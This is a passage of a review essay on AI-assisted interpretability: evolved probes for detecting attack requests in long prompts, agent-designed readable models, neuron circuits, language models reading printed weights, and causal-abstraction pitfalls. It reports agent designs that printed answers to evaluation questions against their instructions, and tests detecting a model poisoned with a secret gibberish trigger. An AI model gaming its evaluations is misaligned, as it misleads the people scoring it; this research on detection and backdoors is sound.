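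The averaging step probably explains much of this. Suppose one harmful token has a value of 10 and a weight of 148, and every other token has a value of 0 and a weight of 1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 10 × 148/247, or about 6. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the harmless tokens lower the average to about 0.015, which is too small to reveal the attack.

Kramár and colleagues gave the attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. The system scores each new version automatically and uses the best ones as examples for the next round. After about 2,500 designs, AlphaEvolve closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible probe. Both designs that the team examined closely replaced the average with something close to a maximum, which in the example is 10 however long the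 prompt is.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (the starting point) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 7.8% | 1.1% | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, later design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| The design that the researchers selected | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe that also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

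The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. AlphaEvolve's later design and the researchers' own were effectively tied, with the researchers' design winning 51% of the time when the team resampled the results. Training the original probe on long prompts worked slightly better than either design, but was 22 times as expensive.

I would call this recombining, though close to its upper end. AlphaEvolve came up with taking the maximum without anyone suggesting it, and the early design is little more than that maximum plus a final layer. But earlier probes had taken the maximum of a running average over the text, and AlphaEvolve applied a similar step to an attention probe. Comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators" made its later programs sound more original than they probably were. Kramár and colleagues blame their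 prompt, which asked for crazy ideas.

Part of the apparent progress was also luck. A probe's error depends on the random values its training starts from, so a search can keep a design because of a lucky start. Kramár and colleagues believe that the large early drop in error came from such "climbing randomness", and the gains on their held-out tests were smaller than those seen during the search. They reduced the problem by scoring each design on several random starts. Because they kept separate test data, the gain that remained on those data is more convincing than the 0.97 on SynthSAEBench.

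### Models that other models can read

Agents can also design new models that are easy to explain from the start. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, asked coding agents to do this for models that predict a number from a table of data. Each model has to print a description of itself, and a second language model, usually GPT-4o, answers questions using only that description. For instance, a simple model might print

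y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

One question could be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 5.97). A harder one could be which x₀ gives 8.95 (the answer is 3). In Singh and colleagues' illustration, the language model correctly worked out the output of such an equation from its inputs but got a question wrong when it had to work back from the output to an input, even though the equation contained everything it needed.

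The share of correct answers is the model's readability score. An agent edits the code, measures readability on 43 questions and accuracy on 65 datasets, records the results and tries again. Nine runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced 467 designs. Singh and colleagues then tested readability on 157 new questions.

With TabPFN, the most accurate existing model, GPT-4o could answer only 17% of the new questions. With HingeEBM, one of Claude's designs, it could answer 71%, and HingeEBM was nearly as accurate as TabPFN. Ordinary linear regression was about as readable, at 69%, but much less accurate. Some other designs printed answers to the original 43 questions, which the agents' instructions forbade, and their scores dropped on the new questions.

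The designs also helped agents analyze data. Singh and colleagues gave ten of them to four data-analysis agents, whose average ratings on a benchmark of 13 datasets rose by between 8% and 73%. When the researchers instead recommended existing packages of readable models, the ratings changed by only −2.4% to 3.4%. GPT-4o gave the ratings, with analyses by human experts for comparison.

These designs are also recombinations, and Singh and colleagues describe them as novel combinations of existing algorithms. Eight of the ten leading designs use a fairly standard predictor and are inventive in how they describe it. HingeEBM, for example, predicts with curves whose slope can change, but prints a single slope for each input. If an effect is 1 per unit up to some point and 3 per unit beyond it, a printed slope of 2 is wrong on both sides. The language model reading the description may still answer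 most questions about the predictor correctly, so a high readability score does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

The project's most original idea was probably to measure readability for a language model instead of a person. The researchers came up with it and built the score around it before the agents started.

### Is importing a method a kind of invention?

LISTA is the only one of these cases in which an agent clearly borrowed a method from another field, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was an invention. The researcher was amazed by it but thought that an expert in both SAEs and the older work on dictionary learning would probably find it obvious.

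There is a good case for calling it an invention. The task file told Claude to spend time on related fields but did not mention LISTA, and the researcher had never heard of it. Claude also had to adapt the method, because the 2010 paper does not contain an encoder that learns its own dictionary and stops after one correction. If methods borrowed from other fields did not count as inventions, some of the best human work would not count either. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition depended on Fourier transforms, which are much older than neural networks.

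LISTA was new to the person running the experiment but much less so to the field. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that an ordinary SAE already has the form of single-layer LISTA, so Claude had added part of a second layer to an algorithm that SAE researchers were using under another name. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind the Gemini probes recalled that such algorithms were familiar in 2024, and that their own team had used one with its dictionaries.

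I think Claude's import counts as a modest method invention. The comparison with Fourier transforms supports importing methods in general more than it supports this case, because Nanda and colleagues imported new units, while Claude imported a better way to calculate the strengths of the same latents. An agent could reach a new basis by importing one, but it would have to borrow the units and not just the procedure.

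Even modest borrowing from other fields may be unusual. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) warn that research agents have a limited "ideation radius", and that chasing small improvements can turn them into flexible tools for adjusting settings. Claude showed some of this on SynthSAEBench, where it tended to keep building on the first ideas that worked and needed some nudging to try very different ones.

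### Starting from a score instead of a puzzle

Each of these agents started with a working program and a number to improve, not with something in a network that nobody could explain. The Gemini probes had to detect requests for help with an attack, which did not require knowing how Gemini represents attacks. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the agent wrote the models, so it was already clear how they worked.

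SynthSAEBench comes closest to studying a network, but it uses a program that adds up randomly chosen directions instead of a network, and nothing computes with the sums. Every feature is a direction by construction, so latents are the right kind of unit. If Claude had proposed circles instead, the score would rightly have fallen, because the data contain no circles. The experiment could show that an agent can improve an SAE, but it could not test whether an agent would discover that an SAE was the wrong tool.

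Nanda and colleagues worked in a different order, starting with neurons whose ripples made no sense one at a time. Someone had to think of describing neurons by their frequencies before anyone could ask an agent to raise the share of neurons that follow a single frequency.

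## Changing the unit of analysis: neurons and raw weights

Two lines of work from 2026 used units other than SAE latents. One returned to single neurons, which many researchers had given up on as units for language models. The other skipped activations and gave a language model the printed weights, the fixed numbers that a network learns in training and then applies to every input. People chose the units in both cases, which leaves open what the AI contributed.

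### Neurons as the nodes of a circuit

The usual objection to using neurons as the unit of analysis is that many are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons it takes to reproduce just one behaviour. They used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a public language model. The model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and to "have" than to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

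Call the strength of this preference m, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing working)

A second score, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit switched off and everything else left on, so lower is better. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with every component switched off. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If everything except the circuit gives 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05, which means the rest of the model can do very little of the task without it.

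Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured them at the MLP's output. An MLP calculates its neurons' activations and then mixes them to form its output. A change in one neuron therefore changes almost every position in the output, so a circuit made of output positions needs a great many of them. Measuring the activations before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

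The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, took ten backward passes through the network and gave noisy results. Their method, RelP, needs one pass. It treats the network as linear by freezing the nonlinear steps at the values they take on the current input. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on sentences that weren't used to select the neurons. SAE latents did no better for the same number of units, and they leave an error term, which neurons don't.

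Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the same model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons. The 23 they picked out by hand fell into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering changed the top answer for five of the six groups. A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions.

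The six groups match those in an earlier study by other researchers, who used learned units in a different model. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but they already knew the six groups and chose 23 of 257 neurons for their meaningful descriptions. This makes the match less surprising, and the steering results are better evidence.

Language models had written the neuron descriptions in earlier work, and a program ranked the neurons, but people decided to return to neurons and chose where to measure them. The result also doesn't answer the original objection, because a neuron could contribute to verb agreement and serve ten unrelated functions in other texts, and the agreement circuit would look the same.

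### The cat and car neuron

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, went further in an essay of 15 October 2026, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argued that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers, including himself, had failed to see it. In a 2020 paper, he and his co-authors had used one neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 as a textbook example of mixed meanings, because it responded to both cats and cars.

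Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length on his Substack, thezvi. Cammarata had seen the images that most strongly activated the neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds considering what single feature they might share. He decided it was a V shape, found in the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. He then counted more than a hundred neurons in the same network that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

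Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. These images are better evidence for the V-shape label than cats and cars are, because the old label doesn't predict how the neuron responds to a pool table. Cammarata has since qualified the claim. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that a 30 October revision describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If a cat's face activates it more than an equally pointed piece of folded paper, "V shape" is an incomplete description.

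Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization". A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The meanings in such a neuron are related, whereas superposition would put unrelated ones together.

You can find some connection between almost any two phrases if you look long enough. Saved copies of a network from different stages of training would give a fairer test, because "iy" should appear before "diy", and "diy" before "do it yourself".

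Some cases depend less on the observer. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random letters and digits. He decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". Anyone can check that connection by running a decoder.

Cammarata worked alongside AI tools when he re-examined an older language model, which presumably let him examine far more neurons. The V shape was his own idea, though, and came from looking at a familiar grid of pictures. He has said that when he gets stuck, he asks how he would describe the neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. A person could put that question into an agent's instructions, and it might have helped agents like MAIA, which began with nouns such as "chins" and "neckties".

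If Cammarata is right about this neuron, the short explanation was already available in the old units and nobody had tried it, so the neuron's basis had not failed.

### Why 90% is not comparable with 1.7%

Much of the excitement came from a single comparison. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had managed to interpret only 1.7% of a language model's neurons, and the essay put the figure for a newer model at about 90%. thezvi points out that these figures do not measure the same thing. An intermediate result for the older model makes the differences easier to see:

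| | 2023 project | Re-examination, 2026 | Preliminary audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What the researchers counted | 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Result | 1.7% interpreted | About 70% have one main meaning | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different networks, count different units and use different standards. A pole is one side of a neuron, either its positive or its negative activations. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single main job on each side. Those neurons could still have two unrelated jobs, one on each side.

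The two results for GPT-2 XL are for the same network, and chance can't explain the rise to 70%, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the standard also changed. In 2023 an automated system had to produce a description that worked, whereas the newer estimates count any neuron with one main meaning, even if it has small offshoots. A neuron that responds to cooking in 80% of cases and to chemistry in the other 20% could count as having one main meaning, although the label "cooking" would be wrong a fifth of the time.

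Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and led the modular addition study described earlier, objects to this looseness. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Nanda also worries that neuron labels would give an incomplete picture even if each were correct. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active alongside a representation of socks. The neuron's label would be correct but wouldn't reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. In the terms used earlier, Nanda's objection is about the rules for combining the units of the neuron basis, whereas Cammarata's estimates are about the units themselves.

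Cammarata expects the combinations to become easier because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls the strongest form of this view highly speculative, the language-model audit preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis. He also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters and says a technical companion paper will give the details. The 90% is one team's judgement of its own labels until other people can apply his standard to the same neurons and compare their answers.

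### Astra reads printed weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post about what they called weight-space programming. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model released two months earlier, what the networks did. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises their main readings:

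| Networks | Question | Astra's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four that play simple video games | Which game? | 4 of 4 right |
| Three that generate images, with 23,824 weights each | Which shape? | 3 of 3 right, though Astra drew outlines and the networks draw filled shapes |
| The middle layers of three small language models | Which language did the model learn? Which attention heads copy earlier text? | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads right for all three models |
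| Pairs of versions of the language model Gemma 3 270M, one of them trained to flatter its user | Which one flatters? | 0 of 4 right from weights alone; all 3 pairs right once Astra could view attention patterns |

Astra had a Python session for the language models, but it had no tools for the games and shapes and could not run those networks.

Astra also repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. In a single reply, Astra changed about 6,000 of the network's 171,664 weights (3.5%), and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

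Kundu criticises the MIT team for making only one to four attempts at most tasks, stating no grading rules and reporting no controls. But *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes one control from the MIT work, a test with shuffled weights. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the test. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts with the original weights, but did no better than chance with shuffled ones.

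Shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix destroys what a network does, but reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change it, provided that each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A reader that follows what the network calculates should therefore still work when neurons are reordered but fail when weights are shuffled.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, ran this second test on two networks with 105 weights that predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. They reordered the neurons and flipped the signs of half of them in a way that cancels out. After the rearrangement, Astra's estimate of the strength of a relationship went from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other. Astra was therefore not recognising a memorised list of numbers.

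Kundu tested the opposite mistake, finding meaning where there is none, by showing Claude ten untrained networks. It called all ten untrained.

### Most of the answer is in the first layer

The networks' inputs help explain how a language model can recognise a game. Each network takes a 10-by-10 board as input, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If no obstacle ever appears in a certain square, the obstacle input for that square is always 0. Training adjusts a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so the weights from that input stay close to their small starting values.

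If each input square feeds four neurons, an unused square might have the weights 0.01, −0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, and a busy one 0.6, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Squaring the weights, adding them up and taking the square root gives their overall size, which is about 0.03 for the unused square and 0.86 for the busy one. A map of these sizes shows the paddle's row along the bottom in Breakout and the maze's corridors in Pac-Man. As Goworek and colleagues note, the blogger Sean Goedecke made such maps with a few lines of code, and a person can read them at a glance.

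The maps show where things happen but not what the actions do. To find out whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT study, two of them their own designs, and asked Astra about each one three times:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" does nothing | That the ship fires the hazards |
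| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by doing nothing while standing on it | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the game's name | Which action hits a mole |
| A shooter stays on the middle row and fires up and down at targets | The single row; in one run, that "up" and "down" fire at targets | In the other two runs, the shooting; in all three, that missed shots reappear on the far side |

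The successful shooter run is the best sign of something beyond a map. The "up" and "down" actions had strong, specialised weights even though the player never leaves one row. From this, Astra inferred with only 64% confidence that these actions must do something other than move the player.

When the details did not fit, Astra tended to name a familiar game. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs, although it described the play almost correctly. Claude made similar mistakes in Kundu's study. In all 15 runs, it said that small language models had learned English, which was wrong for the models trained on Python code and on Japanese in Roman letters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave Claude small image classifiers and found that it mistook networks trained on fast-food images for ones trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small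 photographs. Claude also labeled an output "frog" when the output's main feature responded most to trees.

These mistakes occur where the weights contain little information about the question. Weights can show that a head copies text, and Claude named the copying head in all 15 of Kundu's runs. But they don't show whether the text was English, particularly when someone has removed the layers that connect the model to its alphabet, so Claude gave the most likely answer.

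### Computation matters more than access to the weights

Liu and Yang wanted to know whether the weights themselves mattered. They trained networks on simulated patients and hid a relationship in most of the networks: the risk of death rose either once one laboratory value passed a threshold or only if two laboratory values were both high. Astra had to write a simple formula that imitated the network. Astra succeeded if the formula included the hidden relationship with the right sign and at least half its real strength.

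Astra worked under three conditions: reading the weights without tools, using a calculator that held the weights, and using a calculator that only returned the network's predictions.

| Weights in the network | Reading, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
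| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the failures at 3,457 weights, Astra wrote that it could not carry out all the arithmetic it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the prediction changed around one average patient and assumed the same slopes held for every patient. The slopes were correct, but a formula that adds a separate term for each laboratory value cannot represent a risk that appears only when two values are high together.

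When it had the calculator, Astra did as well without the weights as with them. In all six attempts, including three without the weights, it also identified women farmers over 65 as a group whose deaths had been under-recorded in the training data. A short program that tried combinations of patient characteristics found nearly the same group in under a second, but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang designed the program knowing roughly what kind of group to look for, while Astra had to devise its own search.

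This result is less damaging to weight reading than it sounds, because Liu and Yang asked only what the networks predict. Two networks that make identical predictions by different methods would have the same correct answer in their test, and finding out which method a network uses still requires looking inside it. The networks also had at most 20 inputs, and their outputs changed smoothly, so a few thousand well-chosen queries could reveal nearly all of their behavior. Researchers can query a language model on only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

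### Repairing a network without explaining it

The repaired car is weak evidence that Astra understood the fault, because someone can fix a network by overriding it. Kundu asked Claude to repair two other failing controllers. One never got a car up a hill, and Claude's edits raised its success rate from 0% to 100%. The other hovered a lunar lander without landing it, and its success rate rose from 0% to 85.6%. Both repaired networks used control strategies already known from textbooks.

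Astra may have done the same for its car. It changed about 6,000 weights, which is more than enough for a new driver. The entire Breakout player it wrote from scratch in another experiment has only 815 nonzero weights.

The MIT team's best-known repair involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Astra used code and test runs of the model to trace the repetition to a direction that two layers were adding to the activations. After Astra subtracted that direction, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

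In Kundu's replication, Claude fixed the same model differently, by editing only its output. It changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to finish its reasoning, and made its choice of words more random. With 50 batches of test runs, Claude raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1%. The extra randomness alone raised it to about 21%. Both this edit and the earlier one raised the score, though they were made in different places, so a higher score doesn't prove that an edit was made where the problem originates. Critics cited by Goworek and colleagues add that both edits raise the score by stopping the repetition, not by improving the model's mathematics.

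Precise edits are harder. In Liu and Yang's study, Astra had to raise the predicted risk for the women farmers without changing anyone else's. Its best attempts corrected most of the error but slightly shifted the predictions for other patients, and a program that ran in 0.2 seconds did a little better than Astra with the calculator. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests models on reading, repairing and writing weights, concludes that the models lack the precision to patch large language models without serious side effects.

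### A new method or a capable reader?

Takehi and colleagues had the idea of showing a model only weights. Astra chose how to read them, and its visible steps were mostly old ones. To find the copying heads, it multiplied weight matrices together to see which information one head passes to another. Nelson Elhage and others introduced this technique in a 2021 paper. Astra chose the right method without the MIT team mentioning it, but applied it unchanged, which ranks below tuning on the scale used earlier.

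Goworek and colleagues cite Nanda's verdict that Astra is "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". Fazl Barez of Oxford University says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that this is probably because the model trained on accounts of people doing the same thing.

Raw weights are not a new unit either, because the neuron basis already includes them as its rules for combining neurons. Astra's answers consisted of games, shapes, attention heads and directions, all of which people already used to describe networks. Reading weights directly leaves out the activations but does not enlarge the hypothesis space.

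Because OpenAI hides Astra's reasoning and Anthropic provides only a summary of Claude's, nobody can follow every step from the numbers to the answer, and some of the ability remains unexplained. For example, the inputs to Kundu's Atari networks were the 128 bytes of a game console's memory, which have no layout on a board, so a map of the first layer would not help. Claude still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It may have worked out which bytes mattered and matched them to published notes on what each byte stores, but it could also have relied on something else.

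An unexplained ability can be useful, but it isn't yet a method. Other researchers can repeat a matrix multiplication, see which assumption it depends on and find where it fails. But if they ask Astra about a network and get "Frogger", they can't tell from the answer whether Astra inferred it from the weights or from a familiar name. Activation oracles have the same weakness, and in both cases researchers can ask the model for steps or a program that someone else can check.

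Goworek and colleagues did this with the Breakout player that Astra had written. They asked Astra and Claude to translate its weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The programs also show how the network plays. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

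This explanation is complete and anyone can test it, but it describes an unusually simple network. Astra designed a strategy first and then encoded it by setting only 4% of the weights, many to values in the hundreds, so that the neurons work like switches. Ordinary training sets nearly all the weights of such a network, mostly to small values. Goworek and colleagues do not report a translation this good for any trained network, and the misread mechanics of the new games suggest that producing one would be much harder.

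### Beyond small networks

Printed weights become too long to read as networks grow. In the most compact three-decimal format that Kundu measured, each weight takes about 2.6 tokens. A game-playing network with 13,586 weights takes about 36,000 tokens, which fits easily into a prompt. Qwen3.5-0.8B would need roughly 2 billion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model in Cammarata's audit would need about 84 billion. A reader of a large model therefore has to choose which weights to look at or write code to process them, which is ordinary interpretability research with an unusual starting point.

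Kundu's results for Gemma 3 270M show that this can work. With a Python session and the model's vocabulary, Claude picked the flattering version from the weights in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts in the MIT study. Each attempt was a choice between two versions, so guessing would get all six right less than 2% of the time.

In a harder test, Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each. One was normal, and the other had been poisoned to write gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra could open the files but not run any code. It identified the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poisoning had lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it had been added at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time.

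Astra's successes depended on having a clean model for comparison. A few special tokens that rarely appear in normal text had well-trained weights in one model and seemingly untouched weights in the other. Astra took them for the secret keyword, but they were probably left over from the gibberish. In another test, Astra had to identify which of two small add-ons made a language model malicious. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. But it could not say what the malicious add-ons did.

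Reading weights would be most useful for problems like hidden keywords, because testing a model's behaviour reveals nothing until someone happens to type the right word. Astra could often tell that something was wrong with a model, but it did not find the keyword in any of these tests.

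## Telling a real explanation from one that could fit anything

Astra described networks in familiar terms, which people could check. An agent that invented its own units would also have to translate the network's activations into them. The more freedom it has in choosing the translation, the easier it is to make an explanation fit. With no limits on the translation, a good fit is almost no evidence for the explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for a common definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

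### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. An algorithm here is a series of steps, each of which calculates a value from the input or from earlier steps. The network implements the algorithm if there is some translation between activations and steps such that changing a step in the algorithm leads to the same answer as making the translated change in the network.

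In practice, researchers test this by swapping values between two inputs:

1. Run the algorithm on the first input, but overwrite one step with the value it takes on the second input. Record the answer.
2. Run the network on both inputs and translate the activations of one layer, h₁ and h₂, into new lists of numbers, φ(h₁) and φ(h₂). Certain positions in these lists stand for the step.
3. Copy those positions from φ(h₂) into φ(h₁).
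4. Translate the edited list back into activations and let the network finish.

The network passes a test if its answer matches the algorithm's, and the share of tests it passes is called interchange intervention accuracy. The test is activation patching, except that a function, φ, first translates the activations. If φ changes nothing, the patched units are neurons, and if φ is a rotation, they are directions. But φ can also be a neural network trained to make the answers match.

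### Two algorithms in one XOR network

XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both are 1), then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

Here is a network that computes XOR with two neurons, where a and b are the inputs:

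n₁ = ReLU(1.1a + 0.9b)

n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

It answers 1 if n₁ − 2n₂ is above 0.5. Its four internal states all differ, so a lookup table can convert them into the steps of either algorithm:

| Inputs | State (n₁, n₂) | OR | AND | Only first | Only second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0.9, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1.1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
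| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm hardly needs the table, because OR is 1 whenever n₁ is above 0.5 and AND equals n₂. Swapping either neuron's value between inputs always gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The second algorithm passes only because the table can be arbitrary. To tell "only first" from "only second", the table has to separate 1.1 from 0.9, a difference that doesn't affect the network's answer. Some swaps also produce a combination that no input produces, such as both checks succeeding at once. The algorithm then answers 1, so the table needs a spare state for which the network also answers 1, such as (1.3, 0). With enough entries like this, the second algorithm passes every test too. If both weights in n₁ were exactly 1, the two middle states would be identical and this mapping would fail.

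### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with any algorithm that solves the network's task, given five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why the argument needs it | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | The translation can treat each case separately | Yes, for text and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | The activations identify the input, so the translation can work out every step | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding |
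| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | After a swap, the translation can choose activations that give the algorithm's answer | Apparently true of language models |
| The network has room for the steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Every step has a place, and the spare neurons carry information past the swaps | Likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task on every input | Network and algorithm already agree when nobody interferes | Only once the network has learned the task |

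If the assumptions hold and any translation is allowed, every algorithm for the task passes, so a pass shows only that the network gives the right outputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the translation, or that it would work on inputs not used to build it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such translations.

They used language models from the Pythia family and the Mary and John task described earlier. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then picks the other one. When φ was a neural network, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the skill must have come largely from the translation φ. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they break its last assumption. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn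 the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with a complex enough φ, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly at every stage.

### What makes the test meaningful again

One remedy is to restrict the translation. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the match improved roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's ability, as you would hope if the test was detecting something the model had learned. However, the match was sometimes better than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

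Allowing only rotations could also hide a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information in ways that no rotation would separate. The dilemma in their title is that a strict limit on the translation can make researchers miss what the network does, while a loose one can let them find things that aren't there. They know of no principled way to set the limit. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and never settled it. The problem is worse for an agent that invents a basis, because it chooses both the limit and the translation.

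The other remedy is to test on inputs that differ from the training data in the right way. In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues also used different names for the test, the translation failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model and still worked perfectly on the trained one. A plausible reason is that the translation had memorised the untrained model's activations for particular names. The trained model presumably represents the order of the names in the same way whichever names are used.

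This is only one task, but it suggests that an agent should work out what a lookup table would need to memorise, then change that in the test.

### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied a network that computes XOR and was small enough to check exhaustively. For every possible circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and ran the circuit alone. They also listed the 56 logical formulas up to a certain depth that compute XOR, and searched the network for places where each formula's steps could be happening.

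Researchers can find a circuit and then ask what it computes, or start with an algorithm and look for the part of the network that carries it out. Méloux and colleagues found that neither strategy guarantees a unique explanation. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm fitted different parts of it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. Their program chose which of roughly 32,500 connections between components to keep, and set the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, it searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections:

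| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 connections, 4.1% of those that either used. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would give but still very small. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by 20 searches from different random starting points had only 20 connections in common.

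Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of just three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. On its own, it was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy above 99%, and they conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, so the three together seem to matter far more than most connections. When Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found circuits for each that avoided all three connections.

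These results show that many small parts of GPT-2 can do the task. They are weaker evidence that the whole model uses all of those parts in the same way, because each circuit ran with everything else set to zero, which never happens in ordinary use. Choosing among 32,500 connections also gives the search a lot of freedom to find a circuit that fits. Running the same search on an untrained GPT-2 would help show how much of the success comes from the search itself. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should describe each circuit as a possible mechanism for the task instead of the mechanism, though they don't think circuits are meaningless.

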